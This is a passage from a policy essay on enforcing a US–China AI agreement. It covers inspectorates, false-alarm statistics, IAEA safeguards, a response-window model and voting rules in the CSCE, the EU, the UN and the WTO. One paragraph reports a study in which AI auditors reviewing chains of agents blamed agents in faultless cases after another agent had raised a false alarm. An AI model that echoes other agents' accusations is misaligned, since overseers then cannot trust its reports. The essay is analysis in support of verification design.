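| CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre | Commerce Department, subject to the White House | US government | Voluntary agreements with developers | At the administration's discretion |
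| CnAISDA, a Chinese network of AI safety institutions | Member institutions choose their own staff | Members' own funders | Through members' relations with Chinese laboratories | Up to each member |
| Evaluators embedded in Anthropic and OpenAI | The company decides whom to admit | The company, or a funder it accepts | Inside the company, on agreed terms | Depends on the agreement |
| National intelligence services | Their own government | Their own government | Without the target's consent | When the government chooses |

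CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has more expertise in testing frontier models than any other part of the US government, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI have agreed to let it evaluate their models. But it cannot license or stop a model, and it has little independence. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked for Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while the government carried out a new executive order. Under that order, developers may voluntarily give security agencies up to 30 days of early access for classified testing.

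China has no direct equivalent. CnAISDA, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network whose members include university institutes, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a think tank affiliated with the industry ministry. Several members test models, but the network itself does not. The Cyberspace Administration has real authority, since it requires security assessments from developers of large language models, but its main concerns are online content and data. The Asia Society describes the same problem in both capitals, where the people with authority are not the people who can evaluate frontier models. One CnAISDA member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is also on an American trade blacklist, which would make it an awkward partner for CAISI.

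The embedded evaluators would have the best access, since people working inside a laboratory could notice an unreported training run that satellites would miss. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to admitting outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this. These pledges are voluntary, so the companies can set the terms and withdraw. A company that paid its evaluators would have further influence over them. Both companies are American, so relying on these evaluators would reveal far more about American development than about Chinese development. Beijing might welcome that, but Washington would probably not accept penalties based on it.

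Intelligence services can investigate without a host government's permission, so they are the most likely source of a first clue about a hidden site. But they are poorly suited to judging whether a breach has occurred, because they serve one government, protect their sources, and decide when to share what they know, as the United States did with its evidence on Syria's reactor. The US National Security Agency, which will probably have a large role in testing frontier models, also has an offensive cyber mission. A treaty could let any government submit intelligence as grounds for opening a case, but require inspectors to confirm it themselves before reporting a breach.

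Neither Washington nor Beijing, then, has a body that the other could trust to make findings. The treaty would also need more than skill in testing. The breaches best suited to automatic penalties concern chips, buildings and entry, so the work would be more like the IAEA secretariat's than an AI institute's. The parties would have to create an inspectorate, as Scher and colleagues propose, and its largest funders would probably be the two states it most needed to inspect. Under the UN's scale of contributions, those two pay more than two fifths of the budget between them. If they paid for several years in advance, a threat to withhold money would be less effective. Each government could also have a single say in choosing the head, before either knew what the inspectors would find, and no power to remove that person afterwards. The United States would then be giving up a power that it used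 against Bustani.

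## Setting the standard of proof and the time to answer

Even an inspectorate that no government can influence will make mistakes. It can raise a false alarm by reporting a breach that did not happen, or it can miss a real breach. The standard of proof is how sure inspectors must be before they report a breach. Raising it reduces false alarms but increases missed breaches. Inspectors also usually need longer to meet a higher standard, so the response window may close before they meet it.

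### How often an alarm is right

Suppose inspectors make 200 inspections a year and 1 per cent of the sites, or two, are in breach. Their test detects 95 per cent of real breaches and wrongly reports 2 per cent of complying sites. In an average year they raise:

- 2 × 0.95 = 1.9 correct alarms
- 198 × 0.02 ≈ 4.0 false alarms

Only about a third of the alarms are right, so a treaty that penalised every alarm automatically would punish about two complying sites for each offender. That share depends heavily on how common breaches are. If 10 per cent of sites were in breach, 84 per cent of alarms would be right, but if 0.1 per cent were in breach, fewer than 5 per cent of alarms would be right. So the better a treaty deters breaches, the larger the share of its alarms that are false.

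A clause that demands "98 per cent confidence" could mean that the false-alarm rate must be no more than 2 per cent, or that inspectors must be at least 98 per cent sure of a finding. The first does not guarantee the second, so drafters should say which they mean.

False alarms also fall mostly on the states with the most sites. If half of the inspections took place in the United States, it would face about two false alarms a year, while a country with one site, inspected annually, would wait an average of 50 years for its first. *Deterrence, technology, and the sensible distribution of arms control verification resources* (2011) looks for a formal, objective basis for dividing inspection effort among states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An objective division would still leave this imbalance, because states that are inspected more often get more false alarms.

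### The trade in nuclear accounting

Nuclear inspectors compare a plant's records with what they measure and call the gap "material unaccounted for". Every measurement contains some error, so the gap is rarely zero even when nothing is missing. According to the safeguards glossary of the IAEA, analysts typically treat the gap as significant when it exceeds two or three standard deviations, a measure of how widely such errors normally spread. Suppose that the errors follow the usual bell curve and that a state has removed an amount equal to three standard deviations:

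| Alarm threshold | False alarms at complying plants | Missed breaches |
|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 4.6% | 16% |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.3% | 50% |

Moving the threshold can reduce false alarms or missed violations, but only by increasing the other. Better measurement reduces both, but it has limits. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, considers plants that separate plutonium from spent fuel, where the accounts are typically off by 0.5 to 1 per cent of the plutonium processed. For a pilot plant handling 80 tonnes of fuel a year, that is 4 to 8 kilograms of plutonium, and the IAEA treats 8 kilograms as enough for a possible bomb. Some commercial plants are ten times larger, and an alarm sensitive enough to detect the loss of 8 kilograms there would often sound when nothing was missing.

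The IAEA's goals accept a higher risk of missing a violation than of raising a false alarm. In 1977 an advisory group proposed figures for the quantity of material, detection time, and probabilities of detection and false alarm, which the agency accepted as provisional guidelines. The IAEA generally sets the false-alarm probability at a small value such as 1 per cent. Its usual detection levels for sampling are 20, 50 and 90 per cent, and the real chance can be lower because a measurement may fail to identify a faulty item. Only the highest of these levels would exceed the two-thirds chance of detection needed for deterrence in the example of the ally and the rival.

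Yes-or-no checks largely avoid the trade, because a chip with the right serial number is either in the rack or not. The IAEA's formula for the number of items to check is

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

where N is the number of items, D the number missing and β the acceptable chance of missing the problem. If a site has declared 10,000 chips and secretly moved 1,000 elsewhere, a 90 per cent chance of detection requires checking 10,000 × (1 − 0.1^(1/1000)) = 23 chips at random. An innocent clerical error could still cause a mismatch, but inspectors can settle that by looking for the chip.

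### Testing twice

Inspectors can repeat a doubtful test before reporting. In the example of 200 inspections, a second test with the same error rates gives these results:

| Rule for reporting a breach | Correct alarms a year | False alarms a year | Share of alarms that are right | Breaches detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 1.9 | 4.0 | 32% | 95% |
| Both tests must agree | 1.8 | 0.08 | 96% | 90% |
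| Either test is enough | 2.0 | 7.8 | 20% | Nearly 100% |
| Both must agree, but they share half of the false alarms | 1.8 | 2.0 | 47% | 90% |

If the tests fail independently, requiring both to agree cuts false alarms from four a year to about one every 12 years, and detection falls only from 95 to 90 per cent. But if half of the false alarms come from a cause that affects both tests, more than half of the confirmed alarms are still false.

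The IAEA distinguishes random error, which averages out over repeated measurements, from systematic error, which does not. Suppose inspectors compare a data centre's power use with an estimate of what its declared work should need. Baker and colleagues list making such estimates among the open research problems. If the estimate is too low, a lawful site will look as if it is hiding something, however many meters the inspectors read. A second test should therefore rely on a different kind of evidence, such as the data passing between chips or interviews with staff.

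Examiners can also make the same error because they know each other's conclusions. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) tested AI auditors that review the work of chains of AI agents. In chains of Claude models, the auditor was told that there might be no defect. It still blamed an agent in 62.6 per cent of the faultless cases where an agent had already raised a false alarm, but in only 40.4 per cent of the cases with a real defect. A reviewer who endorsed false alarms at that rate would let through about 2.5 of the four false alarms in the example. The second team should do its work before learning what the first one found.

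The error rates in these examples are invented, and nobody has reliable ones for AI inspections. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that the vast majority of the methods it reviews need years of research, and that many will be hard to make robust against a state determined to cheat. Drafters cannot promise a 2 per cent false-alarm rate today, but they could require a method to achieve a stated rate in trials before its results can trigger a penalty.

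### Why some innocent states get punished

Even two independent tests will sometimes both be wrong. A council might respond by excusing any accused state it believes to be innocent. Green and Porter (1984) use a model of a cartel in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* to give a reason why this would destroy the deterrent.

The firms in the cartel agree to restrict output to keep prices high. They cannot see one another's output, only the market price, which falls if a firm secretly sells more but also if demand is weak. They therefore agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price drops below it, they all go back to ordinary competition for a fixed period, then restrict output again. A firm tempted to cheat weighs the extra profit against the greater risk of starting a price war. If the cartel has chosen the trigger price and the length of the price war well,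 no firm cheats.

Price wars still break out when demand is weak. The firms can work out that nobody cheated, but it is still rational for each to fight the price war, because a firm that restricted its output alone would lose money. If they all ignored low prices, each would have a reason to oversell.

A treaty that deterred every breach would also face time inconsistency, because all its alarms would be false. A council that understood this would excuse every accused state, and once governments noticed, they could breach the treaty without risk.

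False alarms also weaken deterrence directly, since a state that expects punishment anyway has less to lose by cheating. If p is the chance of detecting a breach and a the chance of a false alarm, compliance pays only when

(p − a) × penalty > gain from the breach

A state that would gain 10 by cheating, with a penalty of 15 and a 70 per cent chance of detection, complies if there are no false alarms, because the expected penalty is 0.70 × 15 = 10.5. If 5 per cent of complying states are also punished, cheating adds only 0.65 × 15 = 9.75 to the expected penalty, which is less than the gain, so the state cheats.

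The problem is less severe for a treaty than for a cartel. The cartel's firms see only one price and cannot tell which of them cheated, so every price war hurts them all. Under a treaty, inspectors can return to a site, and a penalty can fall on one state. Green and Porter also point out that in models where firms have perfect information, punishment deters so well that it never occurs. If the breach is a refusal to admit inspectors, recorded in a gate log, hardly any innocent states need to suffer. The argument applies to signals that remain doubtful after inspectors have investigated, such as unexplained power use.

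In an inspection game, the share of breaches depends on a government that knows how the inspectors work, whereas ordinary statistics treats that share as given. In *Inspection games in arms control*, Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996) look for the inspection scheme that would ideally induce the inspected state to comply. *Inspection games*, by Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), describes how the theory extends statistical testing and also applies to accounting, insurance and pollution.

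In the simplest game, an inspectorate that was certain a state would comply would not spend money on inspecting it, and the state would then cheat. Some cheating therefore persists if the inspectorate decides on visits case by case. It does better to announce how often it will inspect and keep to that, even when every recent visit has found nothing. A budget fixed for several years would help it do this.

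*Inspector Leadership Games* (1992) adds that the rates of false alarms and missed breaches are enough to compare inspection procedures only if the players do not care when the inspectors reach their verdict, a condition that matters for AI.

### How much time there is

The IAEA ties its inspections to how quickly a state could turn material into bomb parts. It estimates this would take 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal, 1 to 3 weeks for their pure compounds, 1 to 3 months for irradiated fuel, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. These figures assume the state has already built the facilities and tested the other parts of the weapon.

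Cochran reports that the corresponding goals for detecting a diversion are one month for unirradiated bomb material, three months for irradiated material and a year for low-enriched uranium. A state could therefore finish the metal parts about three weeks before the deadline for detecting that the metal was missing. Cochran considers the short conversion time realistic because he estimates that Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. He also says that limited resources and resistance from member states keep inspections less frequent than the goals require. When the IAEA evaluates its own work, it also gives more weight to accounting for the right quantity of material than to detecting a loss in time, according to FDD (2017), a Washington think tank.

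Cochran argues that the conversion times are too short for IAEA staff to write a report after detection and for the Board to send it to the Security Council, let alone for diplomatic pressure to work.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models how the time available changes during an AI agreement. In the model, two countries agree to stop improving their most capable systems for 36 months while continuing safety research, and one country is six months behind the other. If the follower secretly resumed work on the first day, it would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. Catching up would take longer than the six-month lag because most of the follower's progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and fewer new ones reach it as the gap closes.

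Both countries keep installing chips during the pause, and Gan assumes their computing capacity doubles every six months. A secret programme that starts later has more chips, so it would catch up in 8.6 months if it started a year into the pause and in 5.7 months if it started two years in. The response window shrinks even while both countries keep the agreement and neither improves its systems. Gan measures this window from the start of the secret programme, so it must also cover the time inspectors take to notice the programme.

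A shorter window requires more intensive monitoring, and the countries will not pay any price for it. Gan assigns each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it secretly advances without an answer, and 1.0 if both race. A country caught in time falls back to 1.0, because the other one resumes development. Gan then derives the shortest workable window in three steps:

1. The monitoring rate is the number of findings per month to expect if a country cheats. To deter cheating, it must be at least ln((3.2 − 1.0) ÷ (2.5 − 1.0)) ÷ window, which is 0.383 ÷ window.
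2. Cooperation is worth 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5 more than racing, and monitoring costs each country 27 times the rate. Neither will therefore accept a rate above 1.5 ÷ 27 = 0.0556.
3. The two limits meet at a window of 0.383 ÷ 0.0556 = 6.89 months, the critical window.

The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the agreement is worth, and both countries would rather race. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation would last until month 31.8. At that point the rest of the pause is shorter than the time a cheater would need to catch up, and the model no longer applies. If monitoring cost twice as much, there would be no agreement.

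At the start of the pause in the model, the least monitoring that deters cheating would catch a secret programme in time in only 32 per cent of cases, so a country that cheated anyway would probably succeed.

Gan presents the numbers as illustrations and says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control of AI, from which the payoffs are derived. Some assumptions favour cooperation. If the follower had as much computing capacity as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months and no agreement would hold at the basic monitoring cost. If the leader's own chances of a secret breakout also grew with its chips, cooperation could end at month 12.4. Other assumptions work against cooperation. Gan treats a temporary loss of the lead as decisive, although in the model's main scenario the leader still reaches the most advanced stage first once it restarts. The model also takes chip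 growth as given, whereas a treaty that froze the number of chips as well would remove the time pressure from that growth.

### Comparing the window with real procedures

Any delay between a finding and the response is subtracted from the window. In Gan's example, cooperation ends at month 18.9 with no delay, at month 14.8 with a one-month delay, and at month 10.9 with a two-month delay. The follower needs 12 months to catch up at the start, so a procedure longer than about five months (12 − 6.89) would rule out an agreement from the first day. If monitoring cost half as much, the limit would be about eight and a half months.

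The IAEA Board took nine months to decide on North Korea and between two and three years on Iran and Syria, counted from the first report rather than the breach. It was quicker only with states that had lost a war or come forward themselves. The OPCW penalized Syria four years after the attacks. None of these slower procedures would have fitted within Gan's window.

The response that Gan models is quicker to organise, because a government can resume its own AI development without asking a council. But this ends the pause, which makes a false alarm very damaging. Gan assumes that every finding is true. If false findings instead arrived at a rate of 1 per cent a month and the other country answered each by restarting, the 36-month pause would have a 30 per cent chance of ending because of a false finding. Taking a month to run a second test would prevent most of these mistakes, but would lose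 about four months of cooperation.

### What each remedy costs

Drafters can protect complying states in several ways. The table continues the example in which a test detects 95 per cent of breaches, raises false alarms at 2 per cent of complying sites, and leads to a penalty of 15. It assumes that:

- a second test is independent and has the same error rates;
- a complying state can explain away 90 per cent of false alarms, and an offender 20 per cent of true ones;
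- an interim measure costs the accused state 1;
- a graduated penalty takes 5 after one positive test and 10 more after a second;
- compensation returns the full 15 if a second test clears the state.

| Remedy | Expected loss from breaching | Expected loss while complying | First consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.3 | 0.30 | At once |
| Second test | 13.5 | 0.01 | After the second test |
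| Right to rebut | 11.4 | 0.03 | After somebody judges the answer |
| Interim measure, then second test | 14.5 | 0.03 | At once |
| Graduated penalty | 13.8 | 0.10 | At once |
| Penalty with compensation | 13.5 | 0.01 | At once |

All of these deter a breach worth 10, but a right to rebut would not deter one worth 12. An offender with good lawyers and engineers will sometimes escape punishment by explaining away the evidence, and somebody has to decide whether its answer is convincing. The IAEA already works partly in this way, since it consults the state before a special inspection and may go ahead if the state's explanations are inadequate. A right to rebut does the least harm if the deadline is short, such as the five days in the draft by Scher and colleagues, and if the treaty accepts only explanations that inspectors can check, such as "These chips were under repair at this address."

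A second test weakens deterrence only slightly, but it gives an offender time to move chips or destroy records, much as Syria cleared its reactor site before inspectors arrived. The treaty should therefore set a deadline for the test and specify what happens if the state obstructs it.

Graduated penalties start quickly and hurt an innocent state less. Green and Porter mention a similar possibility, in which the length of a price war depends on how far the price has fallen. But in later work on the cartel model, quoted in the blog post *green porter model and aps1986* (2010), the economist Pearce explains that punishing a wider range of signals more mildly is generally less efficient, because the weaker signals are worse at separating good behaviour from bad. In the nuclear example, a gap of more than three standard deviations is about 185 times as likely at the cheating plant as at a complying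 one, while a gap of between two and three is only eight times as likely. A mild penalty on the smaller gaps would therefore fall much more often on complying states.

That result assumes that governments will carry out the severe penalty. They might waive a penalty of 15 against an ally after one positive test but let a penalty of 5 stand. If so, the graduated version would deter more, even though it uses the evidence less efficiently.

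Compensating wrongly penalized states allows a full penalty to start at once, which preserves speed and deterrence. It is expensive, because the four wrongful penalties a year would require repayments of about 58. If the accusing government had to pay, it would hesitate to share intelligence, and if the inspectorate had to pay, its staff would have a reason not to admit mistakes. A fund that all parties pay into in advance avoids both problems. However, money cannot restore a lost year of research, and compensation set too high might tempt a state to provoke a false alarm.

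Interim measures save the most time. Inspectors could have a suspect cluster switched off while a second team tests the finding. If the cluster was running a secret programme, the shutdown halts it, so the second test no longer uses up the time available to respond. If the finding was wrong, the owner loses a few weeks of computing and can then restart. The measure should lapse on a fixed date unless the second test confirms the breach. Otherwise, a rival could use repeated tips to keep a competitor's lawful data centres idle.

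Remote off-switches for chips would make interim measures faster still, but they are dangerous if the wrong people control them. Baker and colleagues advise caution with verification tools that can also enforce, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Each approval takes time and gives an ally of the accused a chance to delay the order. Switching off a cluster also does nothing about a model that has already been moved elsewhere or a second site that inspectors have not found.

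## Deciding who votes

Many treaties require a vote on the breach or the penalty, even when inspectors are confident and the accused state has had a chance to respond. The simplest way to compare voting rules is to count how many governments, willing to protect the accused state whatever the evidence, it would take to block a penalty.

### Counting friends

The table assumes that the accused state has a seat on the body that votes. The IAEA Board has 35 members. The OPCW's Executive Council has 41 and decides matters of substance by a two-thirds majority of all its members.

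| Rule | Votes needed | Friends needed if the accused votes | Friends needed if it is excluded | What a friend must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | No objection | 0 | 1 (consensus minus one) | Object |
| Simple majority of 35, all voting | 18 | 17 | 17 | Vote no |
| Two thirds of 41 | 28 | 13 | 13 | Vote no, abstain or stay away |
| Nine of the Security Council's 15, with no veto | 9 | 6 | 6 | Vote no, abstain or stay away |

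Excluding the accused state from the vote changes the number of friends it needs to block a motion only under consensus, where its own vote is a veto. On a board of 35 that decides by simple majority, the accused and 17 friends defeat a motion by 18 votes to 17. Without the accused, the vote is tied at 17 and the motion still fails. Where the treaty requires a fixed number of votes in favour, excluding the accused has no effect because it would not have voted in favour anyway. On a 41-member body with a two-thirds rule, the accused would need 14 friends instead of 13 only if the two thirds were counted from the other 40 members.

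Suppose that each of the other 34 governments on a board of 35 independently has a 5 per cent chance of being a friend of the accused. Under consensus minus one, the accused has an 83 per cent chance of having the one friend it needs to block a decision. Under a simple majority it needs 17 friends, and it would have them only about 1 per cent of the time even if each government had a 30 per cent chance of being one. Allied governments tend to vote together, so the 1 per cent figure is too low for a state with a large alliance. Abstentions also reduce the number of friends needed. When the IAEA Board voted on Syria in 2011, only 23 governments voted for or against, so 12 votes against would have been enough to block the resolution.

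A low blocking number also protects states that have done nothing wrong. Under consensus minus one, a single fair-minded government can stop a campaign by all the others, whereas on a board of 35, 18 governments can condemn a rival. Drafters have to judge whether the greater danger is that allies will shield a guilty state or that rivals will condemn an innocent one. If a gate log can establish the breach, condemning an innocent state is harder, so a high blocking number is safer.

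### Consensus minus one in the CSCE

The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), the forerunner of today's OSCE, worked by consensus, so a government could block a decision about its own conduct. According to the CSCE's *Second Meeting of the Council* (1992), ministers meeting in Prague that January agreed that they or their senior officials could act without the consent of the state concerned in cases of "clear, gross and uncorrected violations" of CSCE commitments. The exception covered only political declarations and other political steps taken outside that state's territory, so it did not let them send in inspectors.

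In July 1992 the CSCE used the rule to suspend Yugoslavia, by then only Serbia and Montenegro, over the war in Bosnia. This worked because no other government, including Russia's, was willing to object.

The Prague meeting also welcomed ten former Soviet republics as participating states, and each of them could block a future case. One was Belarus, from which Russia launched part of its 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Belarus alone could have stopped the other governments from using consensus minus one against Russia. The rule gets weaker as an organization grows, because each new member might side with the accused state and block action.

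### Poland and Hungary

Article 7 of the EU Treaty lets the members suspend a government's voting rights for a serious and persistent breach of values such as democracy and the rule of law. Under Article 354 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2020), the accused state neither votes nor counts towards the totals. The Council of the EU's *Article 7 procedures* describes three decisions, and the number of friends needed differs for each:

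1. Warning. Four fifths of the other governments must agree that there is a clear risk of a serious breach. With 27 members that means 21 of 26, so six friends can block it.
2. Determination. The other heads of state or government must agree unanimously that the breach exists. Abstentions do not prevent this, so one friend can block it but has to vote no.
3. Penalty. The Council may then suspend voting rights if 72 per cent of the other members, with 65 per cent of their population, agree (ECNL (2025)). That means 19 of 26, so eight friends can block it, or fewer if their countries are populous.

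The European Parliament must also consent to the first two decisions, by two thirds of the votes cast. But a single ally of the accused state can stop the process before the third decision, however large the majority against that state.

In January 2016, before anyone had opened a case against Poland, Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, said on the radio that sanctions on Poland would require unanimity and that Hungary would never support them, according to DW's *Hungary's Orban backs Poland against Brussels* (2016). Orbán repeated his support a few weeks after the European Commission began proceedings against Poland in December 2017. A Polish deputy foreign minister said that this support "was entirely enough to end discussions about sanctions", according to European Interest. When the European Parliament opened a case against Hungary in September 2018, the Polish foreign ministry promised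 the same day to oppose any sanctions, according to The Financial Express' *Poland pledges to block any EU sanctions against Hungary*.

Neither case got past the first stage, so neither government had to cast the vote it had promised. The EU closed Poland's case in 2024, after a change of government. Hungarian voters removed Orbán in April 2026, and the European Parliament expects to vote in December on ending Hungary's case. tportal's *Mađarska mijenja zakone i vraća europski novac* reports that the European People's Party, which includes the new prime minister's party, wants to end it, while socialists, liberals and greens think it is too early. Ending the case requires a two-thirds majority, which is at least 480 of the 719 members by the count in LB.ua's *ЗМІ* (2026).

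The EU did penalize Hungary by another route, though Article 7 had not. In 2022 it froze funds under a separate rule that protects its budget. The Council applies that rule by qualified majority, so one friendly government could not block the freeze. The Commission has since proposed releasing €4.2 billion, after concluding that measures Hungary announced on 9 September 2026 had resolved the problems, according to Mondo's *Brisel popušta*. Klára Dobrev, a Hungarian socialist in the European Parliament, argues that Orbán's system collapsed because the money stopped. But she is his political opponent, and he stayed in office for more than three years after the freeze.

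The European Parliament has proposed a reform of Article 7 that would end the unanimity requirement, according to the Prague think tank EUROPEUM. But every member state would have to ratify the treaty change, so a single ally of the accused state could block the reform too.

### The duty to abstain at the UN

Article 27(3) of the UN Charter provides that "a party to a dispute shall abstain from voting" when the Security Council tries to settle that dispute peacefully. This rule removes the veto of a permanent member that is a party, but it matters little for an elected member, because an abstention and a no vote have the same effect on reaching the nine votes needed. The duty to abstain does not apply to sanctions or the use of force, so a permanent member can veto a penalty against itself.

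Governments observed the rule at first. *Living with the Veto* (2026), by the research organization Security Council Report, cites a count of eight cases of compliance between 1946 and 1951 and 16 failures to comply between 1952 and 1990. In 1960, Argentina became the last member to invoke the rule when declining to vote, in a dispute over Israel's abduction of the Nazi fugitive Adolf Eichmann from Argentine territory. When Russia vetoed a resolution on its planned referendum in Crimea in 2014, no Council member raised the rule. The other permanent members may have kept quiet because they did not want anyone to question their own votes in later disputes.

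The Charter's wording contributed to the decline. Somebody has to claim before the vote that a "dispute" exists and that a member is a "party" to it, and the Charter defines neither term. In February 1946 the Netherlands asked whether the parties to a dispute over Greece could vote. The Council never answered, because the sponsors withdrew their drafts and the president made a statement instead. Article 7 avoids this problem because a case under it begins by naming the accused state. An AI agreement could do the same by having the inspectors' report name the state that loses its vote.

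Lawyers still disagree about whether the UN rule is in force. Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2014) concluded that obligatory abstentions seemed to have vanished by tacit agreement. In 2025, the legal scholar Akira Kato found no such agreement and considers the duty still binding. At a debate in November 2025, nine speakers from outside the Council, one of them on behalf of 27 states, called on Council members to observe the duty, but no Council member joined the call.

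Reviving the duty would not stop permanent members from using their vetoes to protect allies. The United States has most often used its veto to protect Israel. Russia has vetoed 18 draft resolutions on Syria since 2011, and China joined it on ten of them.

### Removing the friends as well

Drafters could reverse the default, as the WTO does, or take the smaller step of trying to change which governments vote, how their votes count, or who casts them.

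**Excluding declared allies.** Council members have discussed applying the duty to abstain to states that give a party substantial diplomatic, political and military support, according to Security Council Report. A rule based on defence treaties would be easier to apply than one based on "support", but it would produce lopsided results in an AI agreement. The United States has mutual defence treaties with more than 30 countries, while China has one, with North Korea. The rule would exclude most of the United States' friends from voting in a case against it, but hardly any of China's. Rivals could still vote, and governments could avoid the rule by keeping their alliances informal. A narrower rule would exclude any state that is itself facing a case, which would have removed Poland from the vote on Hungary in 2018. But accusers could then take away the vote of an accused state's friend by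 opening a case against that friend.

**Weighted or double majorities.** If votes were weighted by computing capacity, the United States could probably block a penalty alone. A double majority requires separate majorities in different groups. Suppose a council of 21 has seven members aligned with Washington, seven with Beijing and seven with neither, and a penalty needs four votes in each group. This would protect against persecution, because neither bloc could punish a rival without support from the rival's own side. But it would also make shielding easier, because the accused could block a penalty with only three allies in its own group, compared with ten under a simple majority of the whole council.

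A secret ballot would let a small country that depends on the accused for trade or chips vote for a penalty without fear of retaliation, and anyone who bought a vote could not check how it was cast. But secrecy also makes it easier for a government to protect a friend, because it doesn't have to defend its vote in public. Under consensus minus one, a single unidentified government could even block every case. Secret ballots are most useful when the accused is a great power that other members fear, as it would be in the AI cases that matter most.

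Individual experts could vote without instructions from their governments. They are well suited to deciding questions such as whether three rounds of training count as one run. But governments nominate them, and an American or Chinese engineer who votes against the home government may later have to look for work in that country. A single long term and a salary paid by the treaty body would reduce this pressure. Governments would also be reluctant to apply a heavy penalty they had no part in deciding, so the experts should rule only on whether a breach occurred, and the treaty text should set the penalty.

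### A council of two

None of these remedies works on a council of two, which is how the Executive Council in the draft by Scher and colleagues would start. If the United States and China both vote and a penalty needs both votes, each can veto any penalty against itself. If the accused cannot vote, its rival decides alone:

| Rule | If the accused complied | If the accused broke the treaty |
|---|---|---|
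| Both vote | No penalty | No penalty |
| Accused excluded | A penalty if the rival wants one | A penalty if the rival wants one |

Under either rule, the outcome could be the same whether or not there was a breach. A rival might weigh the evidence honestly, but the accused would have no reason to believe that it had. Excluding the accused applies the same rule to both states, but the verdict on each would still depend on what the other wanted.

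The two governments might not use this power. In the earlier example of the ally and the rival, the enforcer gains 2 by punishing a rival. If the rival can answer with a penalty of 15 on the next pretext, the enforcer loses 13 overall, so both would do better to overlook each other's breaches. They would protect each other as Poland and Hungary did, even without being friends. But if relations had already broken down, each might use the next doubtful finding as an excuse to punish the other.

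The United States and the Soviet Union discussed compliance with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in a joint commission, where neither could outvote the other. The United States raised the Krasnoyarsk radar in 1983, and the Soviet Union admitted the breach only in 1989. India and Pakistan are the best precedent for recusal between rivals. Security Council Report calls them the only pair of opponents that each abstained on their own dispute while on the Security Council, India in 1950–51 and Pakistan in 1952–53. The Council's other members could still decide, but if both members of a two-member council recused themselves, no one would be left to vote.

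An even-handed system would therefore need a third party with a deciding vote. Suppose a panel has one American, one Chinese and three members from other countries, and decides by simple majority. If the American and Chinese members always vote for their own side, each government needs two of the other three votes, whether it wants to impose a penalty or block one. The two governments would have to agree on the three members before any case arose, and on a way to fill vacancies that neither could obstruct. Neutral candidates would be hard to find, because most countries with the necessary expertise depend on American chips, Chinese trade or both.

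Both powers might reject such a panel. At the San Francisco conference that founded the UN in 1945, the great powers said they could not be expected to accept a duty to act on a decision "in which they had not concurred", according to Security Council Report. An American senator, Tom Connally, tore up a copy of the draft Charter to show the delegates that they would destroy it if they defeated the veto. Washington and Beijing would probably be more willing to accept outsiders who rule only on narrow questions, such as whether inspectors got into a building, than outsiders who can choose the penalty.

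For some breaches, the parties could do without a vote. Sealed instruments could send both governments the same readings at the same time, and the treaty could specify a consequence for any reading above the limit. The parties would still need an outsider to settle claims that an instrument was faulty. The consequence would also have to hurt both countries about equally, which a ban on chip imports would not.

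## Penalties that go ahead unless stopped: the WTO and the Iran snapback

Under ordinary rules, an accused state's supporters can stop a penalty by blocking the vote to impose it. Drafters can also keep the vote but reverse the default, so that the penalty goes ahead unless those supporters win a vote to stop it. The WTO has handled trade disputes this way since 1995, and the Security Council agreed in 2015 to do the same for its sanctions on Iran.

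### When the loser could block

The WTO replaced the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which governed world trade from 1948. Under GATT, panels heard complaints and wrote reports, but a report took effect only if the members, including the government that had lost, adopted it by consensus. Permission to retaliate, which means withdrawing tariff cuts or other benefits from the offender, also required consensus.

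GATT members authorized retaliation only once. In 1952 the United States was restricting Dutch dairy exports, and the Netherlands asked to limit its imports of American wheat flour to 57,000 tons a year. The members allowed 60,000 tons. Both governments abstained and declared themselves satisfied, and the Dutch never used the permission, according to *Not So Member-driven After All* (Vidigal 2025). In 1988 the European Communities and Canada asked to retaliate over an American tax on imported petroleum. The United States blocked the request, saying that Congress was about to change the law.

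Losing governments let most reports through all the same. The WTO's *GATT disputes* counts 136 reports, of which members adopted 96. The accused government blocked 28 of the others, and the remaining 12 mostly never came up for adoption. But the figures for the two largest trading powers look very different from the rest:

| Accused government | Reports adopted | Not adopted | Share not adopted |
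|---|---|---|---|
| European Economic Community | 16 | 19 | 54% |
| United States | 27 | 13 | 33% |
| All others | 53 | 8 | 13% |

Some of this gap may come from the cases, since the largest economies were defending farm subsidies and other policies with strong support at home. Smaller countries may also have been more afraid to refuse. Either way, the right to block benefited the strongest members most. They also used it more over time, and in GATT's last six years members adopted only 11 of 27 reports.

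The United States blocked some rulings itself. When others blocked rulings in its favour, or when it did not want to wait for a ruling, it decided for itself whether a country had traded unfairly and retaliated under its own law, usually Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. Its chief negotiator later said that stopping this retaliation was a major aim of all the other governments in the talks that created the WTO. The resulting bargain stopped losers from blocking rulings and prohibited members from retaliating without a ruling.

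### The WTO procedure

The WTO's rules are in the 1994 *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes*. All members sit on the Dispute Settlement Body, which makes the formal decisions.

| Step | Article | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| The two governments consult | 4.7 | 60 days |
| Members set up a panel of three experts | 6.1 | By the second meeting that considers the request |
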